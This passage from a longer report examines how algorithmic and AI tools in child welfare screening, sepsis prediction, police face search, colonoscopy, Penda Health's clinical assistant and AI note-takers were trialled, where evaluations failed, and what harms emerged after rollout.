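Critics object that a stepped wedge gives everyone the tool before anyone knows whether it works. In VITAL-MD, all four hospitals had switched over by early 2026, and the results will not appear until 2027. If the results are bad, the trial will already have exposed patients at every site to the tool. Defenders usually reply that the service would have rolled the tool out anyway, so it loses nothing by randomising the order. This is true only if the decision was already final. A service that is still undecided can run a parallel-group trial and withhold the tool from half its sites.

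A stepped wedge can also include interim analyses and pauses. In VITAL-MD, an independent safety board is scheduled to review the trial when the second, third and fourth hospitals switch over. Each review compares the rate of cardiac arrests with the rate in the same months of earlier years. If the rate has risen by more than 50%, the board holds a closed meeting and can then propose changing or ending the trial. Doctors can report a suspicious death to the board at any time.

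This safeguard is real but imprecise. At the first review, only one hospital has used the tool, for 2.4 months. With roughly 3,600 ward admissions in that time, and the Korean average of 2.46 arrests per 1,000 admissions that Park, Kim and colleagues cite, the hospital would have about nine arrests. A rise of more than 50% would mean 14 or more, which chance alone would produce about 7% of the time. If the tool increased arrests by half, the hospital would reach 14 only about half the time. Later reviews have more data, but a tool that raised arrests by a fifth could easily pass all three reviews.

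Some trials have no interim reviews. *Impact of a machine learning algorithm on time to palliative care* (Heinzen, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) describes a stepped-wedge trial at the Mayo Clinic in which an algorithm picks out 40 primary care patients a week who may need palliative care. Specialists check the list, then contact the patient's doctor if the clinic team already has the tool. The researchers planned no interim analyses and no monitoring committee because they considered the risks minimal. That is reasonable for wrongly flagged patients, since two doctors consider each case before any treatment. But if a patient's team doesn't have the tool yet, a specialist can decide that the patient needs palliative care without telling anyone. An interim analysis that found a clear benefit could have shortened the wait for the tool.

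Pauses would help more than reviews alone, because good data take time to prepare. VITAL-MD leaves seven days between periods, but its researchers were still cleaning the data more than six months after the last patient entered. A service could instead pause halfway, in period 3 of the four-hospital design, when hospitals A and B have the tool and C and D do not. Holding that arrangement until the data were properly analysed would create a small parallel-group trial, and managers could still keep the tool out of C and D if the results were bad. If the tool works, however, C and D would wait longer for it.

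A service can also limit its initial commitment. Every officer in the Avon and Somerset study got the new training, but the other police forces in England and Wales did not get it until after the evaluation. The College of Policing, which developed the course, is now helping to introduce it across the country.

None of the trials described here stopped early for harm. VITAL-MD completed all its planned switches, and the Swedish trial comfortably passed its safety check. The wider record looks similar. In *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials of medical AI and classified 40 as positive, nine as neutral, four as mixed and one as negative. But this tally is weak evidence about rare harms, because they classified the trials by their main outcome, often diagnostic accuracy or symptom relief,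 and partly by the researchers' own interpretation of the results.

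## Harms found after full rollout

Most of the tools below reached full rollout without a silent or randomised trial. Some of their faults were present from the first day, and a short test could have found them. Others developed because records, patients or staff changed during use.

### Seventeen months of wrong scores

The first version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, launched in August 2016, combined two models. One predicted whether a court would remove a child within two years if the county investigated, and the other predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. Screeners saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the report. If a child scored 18 or more on the removal model, the software marked the report for "mandatory" investigation, though a supervisor could override this.

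According to Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the developers ran the tool on old records in the county's system before the launch and checked that the scores matched their own. This could show that the software calculated scores correctly, but not what data would be available to it while a call was still being processed.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that some database queries wrongly returned zeros during live calls. A parent with several earlier reports, for example, could appear to have none. Allegheny County DHS describes a likely cause: some of the code searched the tables of finalised records while the data for a new call were still in temporary tables. Researchers who later extracted the same records would have found them complete. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic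 Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) dates the wrong scores from August 2016 to December 2017.

The team could have found this fault within weeks by running a silent trial. They would only have had to store each live score, recalculate it a month later from the completed records, and compare the two.

In surveys from September 2016 and February 2017, nearly three-quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. Some of them were probably reacting to other problems, such as duplicate client numbers, which the county fixed in November 2016. Even so, the county had reason to investigate at least ten months before the wrong scores stopped.

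### What screeners did with the wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault as a natural experiment. They recalculated what each score should have been and looked at which reports staff had chosen to investigate. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

When a score was too low, screeners often seemed to discount it. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the others. They investigated reports that should have been labeled "mandatory" at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

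They were less good at catching scores that were too high. Outside the top band, they treated these reports much like any others with the same displayed score. They investigated 57% of the reports wrongly marked "mandatory", compared with 66% of all reports with that mark. Some of those families probably would not have been investigated if the score had been correct, but the study does not show how many.

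This is good evidence against automation bias among these particular workers. They could still open the underlying records, which were correct, and they had learned the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that, given similar reports and displayed scores, senior screeners investigated more often than junior and temporary ones. Experience therefore affects decisions, but that result alone does not show that newer staff were worse at spotting errors.

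### Two before-and-after evaluations

The county decided against a randomised trial, mainly for practical reasons, and commissioned two Stanford researchers to compare outcomes before and after the launch. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018.

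After the launch, investigations more often led to further action or were followed by a new report within 60 days, which the evaluators counted as a sign that screeners had chosen the right children. Investigators never saw the scores, so the scores could not have directly influenced their decisions. Part of the improvement faded over time. Decisions not to investigate may have become slightly less accurate, mostly for children aged four to six, but the county had stopped requiring home visits for that age group at about the same time, so the tool may not have been the cause. The evaluators found no gain in consistency among the 11 screeners with enough cases to compare, though the sample was probably too small to show one.

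The tool also gave wrong scores during 13 of the 18 months after the launch, so the evaluation was largely of a faulty tool. The county says it is unclear whether the technical problems affected the results.

The second evaluation covered a later version of the tool, from October 2019 to March 2021. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) warn that they could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of other policy changes, or work out what would have happened without COVID-19.

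Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate every allegation of abuse as the state defines it, so the tool could affect only the remaining, discretionary reports, which mostly concern neglect. The compulsory investigations therefore provide a useful comparison group. Removals within 180 days fell by 2.7 percentage points after investigations of discretionary reports and by 1.5 points after compulsory ones, so the tool can account for at most part of the drop. The share of investigations that led to an open case fell by about a fifth in both groups, which suggests a cause other than the tool.

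### Did the tool widen racial gaps?

Cheng and colleagues compared screeners' decisions with those that would have followed from the tool's scores alone. If the county had investigated every child scoring 15 or more and nobody else, it would have investigated 71% of the Black children and 51% of the white children whose cases it had discretion over. With screeners using the tool, it investigated 62% and 53% respectively, a gap of 9 percentage points instead of 20. Before the tool was introduced, the gap was 11 points.

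Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) object in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that the comparison with the tool alone is purely theoretical, because the county designed the tool for use with human supervision. They analysed 79,725 discretionary reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the launch, staff were 10.9 points more likely to investigate reports involving Black children, and afterwards this gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among the highest-scoring reports, the gap shrank by 6 points, or about two-thirds.

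Both studies found a smaller gap when screeners used the tool than when they worked alone. The tool could still widen the gap if it made the decisions itself, as in a hypothetical case where 60 of 100 Black children and 40 of 100 white children have high scores.

| Who decides | High-scoring children investigated (Black / white) | Other children investigated (both groups) | All children investigated (Black / white) | Overall gap |
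|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 70% / 60% | 30% | 54% / 42% | 12 points |
| Staff with the tool | 75% / 75% | 25% | 55% / 45% | 10 points |
| The tool alone | 100% / 100% | 0% | 60% / 40% | 20 points |

The tool removes the difference between children with the same score. But the more strictly staff follow it, the more the overall gap depends on who gets high scores. Whether the remaining gap is unfair depends on whether the scores reflect real danger or how much attention the authorities have already given the family.

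The evidence on removals is weaker. Using the compulsory investigations as a comparison group, Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool narrowed the racial gap in three-month removal rates by 1.7 percentage points, or about half. The 95% interval runs from a narrowing of about 3.5 points to no change. They also report that, after the launch, staff less often screened out reports in which a child was removed within six months. For Black children the rate fell from 3.0% to 2.7%, with a one-sided p-value of 0.047, which would be about 0.09 in the usual two-sided test. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool and still work with the county on other projects.

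The county has presented these findings more confidently than the evaluators did. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) says the second Stanford study found that the racial gap in removals was completely eliminated, though its own table shows the result was not statistically significant. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince wrote that gaps in the longer-term outcomes generally narrowed but did not disappear, and that some widened. The county's table also reports that the Colorado trial cut the gap in hospital visits by 56%, but that figure seems to predate the correction of the trial's software error.

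### Objections from families and critics

Critics have long objected that the tool predicts the child welfare system's own decisions instead of abuse. The county replies that a judge orders each removal after hearing from lawyers for the parents, the child and the county. It also cites hospital records showing that 0.65% of children scoring 20 had a visit for self-harm or attempted suicide, compared with 0.03% of those scoring 1. The hospital data are the better reply, but age may explain part of the difference, because many high-scoring children are teenagers, who are more likely to harm themselves whatever their history with the agency.

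Critics including the political scientist Virginia Eubanks argue that the tool singles out poor families because its data come largely from public services. The county answers that receiving benefits lowered the score for 45% of families. It dropped benefits data from the second version in November 2018, though its reason was that the incoming data no longer matched the old records.

Eubanks and the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, an advocacy group, also fear that a county short of money could someday let the algorithm decide. Allegheny County says it never intended this, and its staff often overrode the tool. But in 2019 the county was considering a "stronger approach" to make staff follow very high and very low scores more often. Humans would still be in charge under such a policy, but decisions would be closer to the last row of the table above.

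Allegheny County DHS's 2024 research review describes discussions in which 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers, were mostly negative about such tools. They worried about surveillance and racial bias, and some thought the money would be better given to families. The review says that these concerns did not appear justified and that the participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps. That evidence is relevant to the complaint about bias, but it does not settle whether families should have so much data held on them, or whether the $1.2 million spent on developing and evaluating the first version would have done more good as direct help.

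### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save the patient. Epic's sepsis prediction model was already in wide use when Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents.

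At the alert threshold tested, the model flagged 6,971 stays and identified 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model was most useful for patients whom doctors had not already treated. It found 183 such patients, about one for every 38 stays flagged.

Epic objected that the researchers had not first tuned the model to the hospital. But a different threshold would not have raised the AUC, which measures performance across all thresholds. A silent trial at almost any large hospital would have revealed the low accuracy.

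A less careful silent trial could still have missed that a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection, since the model used antibiotic orders as an input. In 2024 another Michigan team, led by Fahad Kamran, reported that the AUC was 0.62 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and close to chance before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Evaluators therefore need to check the timing of correct alerts as well as their number.

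The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company changed the model's input variables and its definition of when sepsis begins, and started advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 figures therefore apply to an earlier version.

### Searches of stored police photographs

Retrospective face search compares a picture from a crime scene, such as a still from a security camera, with photographs on file. British police have been able to search the Police National Database this way since 2014. In December 2025 the Home Office published the results of tests that the National Physical Laboratory, a government measurement institute, had run on the software.

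The laboratory measured how often a search for someone who was not in the database returned a false candidate. At one setting, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. Officers are supposed to check each candidate before acting, so a false candidate does not necessarily lead to a wrongful arrest, but it can make an innocent person a suspect.

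A laboratory test using photographs of people whose identity and ethnicity are known could have measured this harm before launch, rather than after a decade of police use. A silent trial would have been a worse test, because police often never learn who is in a crime-scene picture.

The Guardian reported that police leaders had learned of the problem in 2024 and raised the match threshold, then reversed the change after forces complained about losing leads. With the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Possible matches include false candidates as well as real suspects, so the drop does not show how much useful evidence the forces lost. By December 2025 the Home Office had bought new software, which it said had shown no statistically significant bias in independent tests.

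### Changes that took time to appear

In Allegheny County, officials changed how they defined and grouped mental-health diagnoses after the developers had built the model. Some diagnoses then became much more or less common than in the data used to build it. A silent trial in 2016 would have missed any change that came later. The county admits that its original quality checks were insufficient. By 2019 it was developing software to warn staff when an input shifted, and it had removed most behavioural-health data from the second version of the model.

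The pandemic changed hospitals much faster. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the three weeks before and after the hospitals began postponing planned operations. Epic's model sent 43% more alerts a day, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. No test on patients from 2019 could have predicted this increase. Many of the remaining patients were seriously ill, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct, but they still added to nurses' work. The University of Michigan's hospital switched its alerts off in April 2020.

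Staff can also change how they work after rollout. In late 2017, Allegheny's hotline was short of staff and receiving more calls than usual. Screeners began sorting reports into three piles by how serious they sounded before running the tool. Some reports in the "not serious" pile received high scores when staff ran the tool, sometimes a week or two later. Frontline managers had not reported the change, nobody was monitoring for it, and the county says it was lucky to notice. A well-staffed pilot would probably not have revealed the problem. The county now tracks how long each report waits for a score.

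Benefits can also fade. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the overall racial gap in investigations dropped sharply in the year of the launch and then partly returned, though the improvement among the highest-scoring reports lasted. An evaluation that stopped after one year would have overstated the tool's benefit.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres that introduced AI to mark possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI before and after its introduction. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three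 months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The main objection is that the study was observational. It compared two periods, and no similar group of doctors worked without AI throughout. The centres also became much busier, with 1,382 examinations in the second period, with or without AI, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without it in the first period. Loss of skill alone would not readily explain that difference, but a heavier workload, a healthier group of patients or chance could.

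If the doctors did lose skill, they lost it within about three months. That is much faster than one would expect of people who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which is a reason to doubt that lost skill is the explanation. But if skill can fade that quickly, even a short pilot could detect the loss by testing staff without the tool. Most pilots test staff only while they have the tool, so they would miss even a large loss.

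A better study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for a year and others to work without it, then have both groups examine patients unaided. Allegheny County could run a version of this by asking screeners hired before and after August 2016 to judge the same past reports without seeing a score.

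## Language-model assistants introduced in stages

Hospitals, councils and police forces have begun to introduce assistants built on language models, often through the same kinds of pilots and trials as older tools. Some check a clinician's notes and suggest changes, while others turn a recorded conversation into a draft record. The most complete public account of a staged introduction comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, sends the officers' notes to an OpenAI language model and shows them the model's advice.

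### The on-request version

From February 2024, clinical officers could ask the assistant for advice by clicking a button and choosing one of several standard prompts. Penda's technology team had first tried the prompts on representative cases in a sandbox, a test copy of the system with no real patients. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% in eight months. Clinicians rated 31% of the responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive.

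Early in this period, Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases, one of which had too few notes to judge (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). On a scale from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding), 64 of the other 99 responses scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3, and none was unsafe. By the rule of three, the true rate of unsafe responses could still have been as high as 3%. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so with the tool in use at 47% of them, a 3% rate would mean more than 5,000 unsafe responses a year.

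A larger review of the same version was much less reassuring. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of Kenyan doctors examine 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The panel found harmful recommendations in 115 responses (7.8%) and rated 37 of these as major safety concerns. The model sometimes misread local abbreviations, for example taking "FGC" (fair general condition) to mean female genital circumcision.

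If 7.8% of responses were harmful, a sample of 99 would contain no harmful ones only about once in 3,000 tries, so the difference must come mainly from how the reviewers judged. The audit gave each response a single overall score, so a long, useful answer with one bad suggestion could still get a 4. The panel answered a separate question about harmful recommendations. It also rated 1,455 of the 1,469 responses as wholly or mostly in line with local guidelines, including at least 101 of the 115 harmful ones.

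The panel may have been too strict. One reviewer raised ten of the 37 major concerns, and when the researchers checked all 37, they found that many were judgement calls. If the major concerns were the only real ones, the audit would have had about an 8% chance of missing them all.

Harmful advice also seemed more persuasive than good advice. Clinicians wholly or partly adopted 58% of the harmful recommendations, but the tool reduced the risk in only 22% of the visits where their first notes had raised a safety concern. A less worrying explanation for part of this apparent automation bias is that most of the major concerns were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. In those cases the tool failed to catch the clinician's mistake, but it did not have to persuade them of anything.

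Penda advertised for doctors to serve on the panel on 30 January 2025, the day it switched on a redesigned version of the tool. The larger review therefore came too late to inform the decision to go ahead, although the small audit did inform it.

### The redesign and the repeating pop-up

Penda redesigned the assistant because many clinicians did not ask for advice, and many who did ask ignored the advice even when it was right. The new version automatically sent the notes to the model whenever a clinician finished typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis. A green tick meant no concerns, and a yellow bell meant advice that the clinician could open or ignore. A red alert appeared as a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

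Korom and colleagues describe several faults that Penda found before launch. In an early design, the model checked the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to reverse.

Another fault produced a loop of pop-ups. A red alert about an earlier step could appear while a clinician was still writing the clinical notes. Clicking to acknowledge it counted as leaving the notes field, so the software sent the unfinished notes to the model. The model flagged them as incomplete, which produced another alert to acknowledge. Engineers fixed the loop by changing the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer triggered a check of the notes.

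Testing did not reveal that the model's answers would slow down when dozens of clinicians used the tool at the same time. Some answers arrived too late to help. Penda's staff noticed the delays when they watched clinicians at work, and engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. A few testers in a sandbox could not have created that load, but a silent trial across all the clinics could have revealed the problem if somebody had measured the delay as well as the quality of the advice.

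### A rollout to half the clinicians

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For everyone else, the model ran in shadow mode. Penda called this a quality improvement study, but it was in effect a randomised trial of access to the model. OpenAI paid for the study, and several OpenAI employees were among the researchers. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579.

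A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. In the main period, which began in March, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The paper's figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. Both rates are very high, and the raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement on treatment errors was 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

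The raters also saw only the notes. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool were writing notes about a fifth longer, because it prompted them to record more detail. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better record-keeping rather than better care. When Korom and colleagues phoned patients a week later, 3.8% in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 40% of patients answered.

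Without shadow mode, the study would have missed that, in the first month, clinicians who could see red alerts left almost as many of the underlying problems uncorrected as clinicians who could not. Managers responded by coaching clinicians and showing each one how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed near 40% in the other. If Penda had stopped after the first month, it would have found a 4% reduction in treatment errors, too small to distinguish from no reduction. The later results reflect the tool combined with close management, which another health service might not provide.

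Clinicians with the tool also triggered red alerts on their first attempt in fewer visits over time, down from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign of learning, the opposite of the skill loss suspected in the Polish colonoscopy centres. They may be right, but clinicians could also have learned to write notes that avoided alerts. Testing the clinicians without the tool would help settle the question.

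Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and Penda's reviewers found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Two of the patients had died. One was an infant with fever and low oxygen, whose clinician had access to the tool. The model had recommended oxygen, but this was early in the rollout, when red alerts did not appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. The other was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the comparison group and did not see the model's several red alerts because the software had hidden them.

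The reviewers judged that both deaths might have been prevented if staff had seen the alerts and followed them. The young adult's death shows that a silent trial can harm patients.

### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

A more independent trial began four days after the rollout study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that they randomised 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. Researchers phoned the patients after three days and again after 14. They counted a treatment as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

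Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, the trial did not establish a benefit.

The likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients were in the control group and only 90 in the group with the tool. At Zimmerman, the numbers were 401 and 1,088. An invented example with two clinics shows what this can do:

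| | Treatment failures without the tool | Treatment failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with few failures | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic with many failures | 45 of 1,500 (3.0%) | 60 of 2,500 (2.4%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 72 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic, but the failure rate across both clinics is slightly higher with the tool, because most of the patients treated with it attended the clinic where failures are common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The trial's model compared patients within clinics and also adjusted for differences between clinicians, so that one busy clinician with many failures could not dominate the result. The rollout study had avoided much of the problem by splitting the staff of each clinic in half.

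The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is not strong evidence. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, which makes such agreement more likely. The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of failures. By the standard formula, with their assumed design effect of 1.5, confirming a fall the size of the adjusted estimate would take about 40,000 patients. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, puts the number needed to detect a meaningful difference at about 139,000.

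Clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes. Experts were more likely to approve of their diagnoses and treatment plans, with odds ratios of about 1.7. Headlines such as the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* are based mainly on these ratings. But the trial found no clear difference in specific decisions, such as whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly for fever or started treatment for high blood pressure.

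The two 2025 studies ran at different times, so no visit counts in both, but they almost certainly shared participants because Penda had little more than 100 clinical officers. If the trial assigned clinicians without regard to their earlier groups, about half of its control clinicians had already had access to the tool for up to eleven weeks. Any lasting lessons from it would have improved their care and made the tool look less useful. A set-up error also briefly gave some control clinicians access during the trial. The two studies of the 2024 version did overlap in time, since the Kenyan panel reviewed visits from the period that Obong'o and colleagues analysed.

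### Unsafe alerts in the trial and none in the audit

As part of the trial, six Kenyan family doctors assessed 1,000 responses that had produced red alerts. They judged 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 clearly so, a total of 4.2%. This appears at first to contradict the audit, where the upper limit was 3%.

The samples are not comparable, however. The audit sampled all kinds of visits in which a clinician had asked for advice, while the trial's sample contained only red alerts, issued when the model classified something as seriously wrong. In the rollout study, the model's first response was red in roughly 40% of visits. If the same was true in the trial, with one red alert in each such visit, about 1.7% of visits would have had an unsafe alert. At that rate, an audit of 99 cases would have an 18% chance of finding no unsafe alerts.

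The true figure could be higher, because the doctors reviewed only red alerts, not yellow or green responses. They would have missed any green tick beside a dangerous prescription, an error that may do more harm than a poorly worded warning.

Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 of the 1,000 cases. In 716 cases, the doctors thought clinicians had made the wrong choice about whether to follow it. Clinicians had followed the advice only partly or not at all in at least 521 of those. Since the doctors rated 92% of the advice as safe, the more common mistake was probably ignoring good advice.

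No serious event in the trial appeared to result from the tool. With 4,693 patients in the tool group, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,600 for the rate of serious harm from the tool, but only if reviewers would have recognised every such harm. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### AI note-taking for doctors

An AI note-taker, often called an ambient scribe, records a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Most evaluations examine whether this eases the burden on doctors. Every study in the rapid review *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* examined that burden in some form.

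Some of these studies are simple before-and-after comparisons. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. The study had no control group, and people may feel better for a month after receiving a welcome new tool, regardless of its effect on their work. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* shows the risk of relying on impressions. Most doctors in that pilot reported saving hours a week outside clinic, but computer logs showed that even frequent users saved an average of only 13.6 minutes a day on notes.

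Randomised trials followed in 2025. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a trial led by Paul Lukac at the University of California, Los Angeles, assigned 238 doctors to Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or their usual way of writing notes. Over two months, time spent on each note fell by 9.5% more with Nabla than in the control group. With DAX Copilot, the difference was 1.7% and could easily be chance. Doctors used the products in only about three visits in ten, which probably reduced any effect.

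The UCLA trial measured errors by asking the doctors, who reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". The researchers also recorded one mild adverse event. Doctors can report only the mistakes they notice, so if a draft omits a patient's mention of chest pain and the doctor signs it without noticing, the survey results will not include that error.

The University of Wisconsin ran a stepped-wedge trial in which 66 doctors and other practitioners were randomly assigned to start using Abridge's AI note-taker in one of three waves. Its main outcomes were professional fulfilment and burnout. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that the share with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*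 reports that time spent on documentation fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day and that fulfilment did not rise significantly.

The Wisconsin team checked for errors more thoroughly than UCLA did. Professional coders reviewed the diagnosis codes on 6,110 notes, half of them written with AI, and gave the AI notes 6.9 out of 10 for compliance and the others 5.9. But practitioners chose when to use the software, so the two sets of notes may have come from different kinds of visits.

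The team also scored 7,966 notes for quality, apparently with another language model as the judge, since the trial's playbook includes one. Accuracy averaged 4.44 out of 5, which is good, but a small number of notes could still contain an invented symptom or a wrong dose. A language model acting as judge may also miss the kinds of mistake that such models make. The scores would be more useful if doctors who had been in the room had checked a sample of the notes against the recording.

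RT Magazine describes a study, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2026, in which 11 AI note-takers and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five visits. Thirty raters, who did not know which notes were AI-written, scored the human notes higher every time. However, the clinicians had no other patients waiting, and nobody corrected the AI drafts, although doctors are supposed to do so in practice. The study is therefore better evidence about how much correction the drafts need than about the quality of the notes that end up in patients' records.

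Average quality can also hide differences between patients. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of 27 sources, includes an emergency-department pilot in which notes about children were of lower quality.

### Social workers' records and police reports

Errors matter at least as much in social work, where a sentence in a file can affect a family for years. In February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published research on AI transcription in social care. It interviewed 39 social workers across 17 councils in England and Scotland. Many valued the time they saved and said they could pay more attention to the person in front of them.

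Some social workers had also found serious mistakes. In one case, the software's summary indicated that a client had suicidal thoughts, although the client had never mentioned suicide. The social workers varied greatly in how long they spent checking the drafts. Interviews can reveal that such errors occur in real cases, which a study of time saved would not, but they cannot measure how often the errors occur or how many get past the social workers' checks.

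A council could measure the error rate without a large trial. It could keep the recordings of 300 meetings, with consent, and ask experienced social workers to compare each final record with what people said. If they found no invented risk to a child or adult, the true rate could still be 1%. The council would learn far more about safety from even this modest result than from a figure for minutes saved.

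Police forces in the United States use similar software to draft reports from body-camera audio. Its main selling point is that it saves time. *No Man's Hand* (2024), by Ian Adams and colleagues, tested this in a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers and 755 reports. AI assistance did not significantly change how long a report took to write, either in the trial or in a wider comparison of 6,084 reports over a year. The trial was not designed to measure whether the reports were accurate.

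Some of these mistakes are so absurd that an officer will delete them. The local station Fox 13 reported that a draft in Heber City, Utah, had an officer turning into a frog, because the film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. An error that changes "I didn't hit him" to "I did hit him" is easier to miss and far more dangerous.

Evaluators need the AI's original draft of a police report to see what an officer corrected. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Axon's Draft One, a leading product, did not save these drafts. A California law that took effect in 2026 requires police to keep the first draft, which should make it possible to study errors in California.

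| Assistant | Design | Main outcome | How evaluators looked for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, January to April 2025 | Randomised within each clinic | Clinical errors in notes | Doctors rated 5,666 visits |
| AI Consult, April to July 2025 | Randomised across clinics | Treatment failure within 14 days | Doctors reviewed failures, notes and red alerts |
| Note-takers at UCLA | Randomised, with a control group | Time spent on each note | Survey of the doctors using them |
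| Note-taker in Wisconsin | Stepped-wedge trial | Fulfilment and burnout | Quality scores and a check of diagnosis codes |
| Social-work transcription in Britain | Interviews | Social workers' experiences | Examples that they recalled |
| AI-drafted police reports | Randomised trial | Time spent on each report | Not an outcome of the trial |

The studies of AI Consult focused mostly on errors, perhaps because the tool is meant to prevent them. Note-takers are meant to save work, so researchers tend to measure staff workload. A service that adopts a note-taker on that evidence knows much more about the benefit to its staff than about the risk to the people described in the records.

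### Free text, new tasks and changing models

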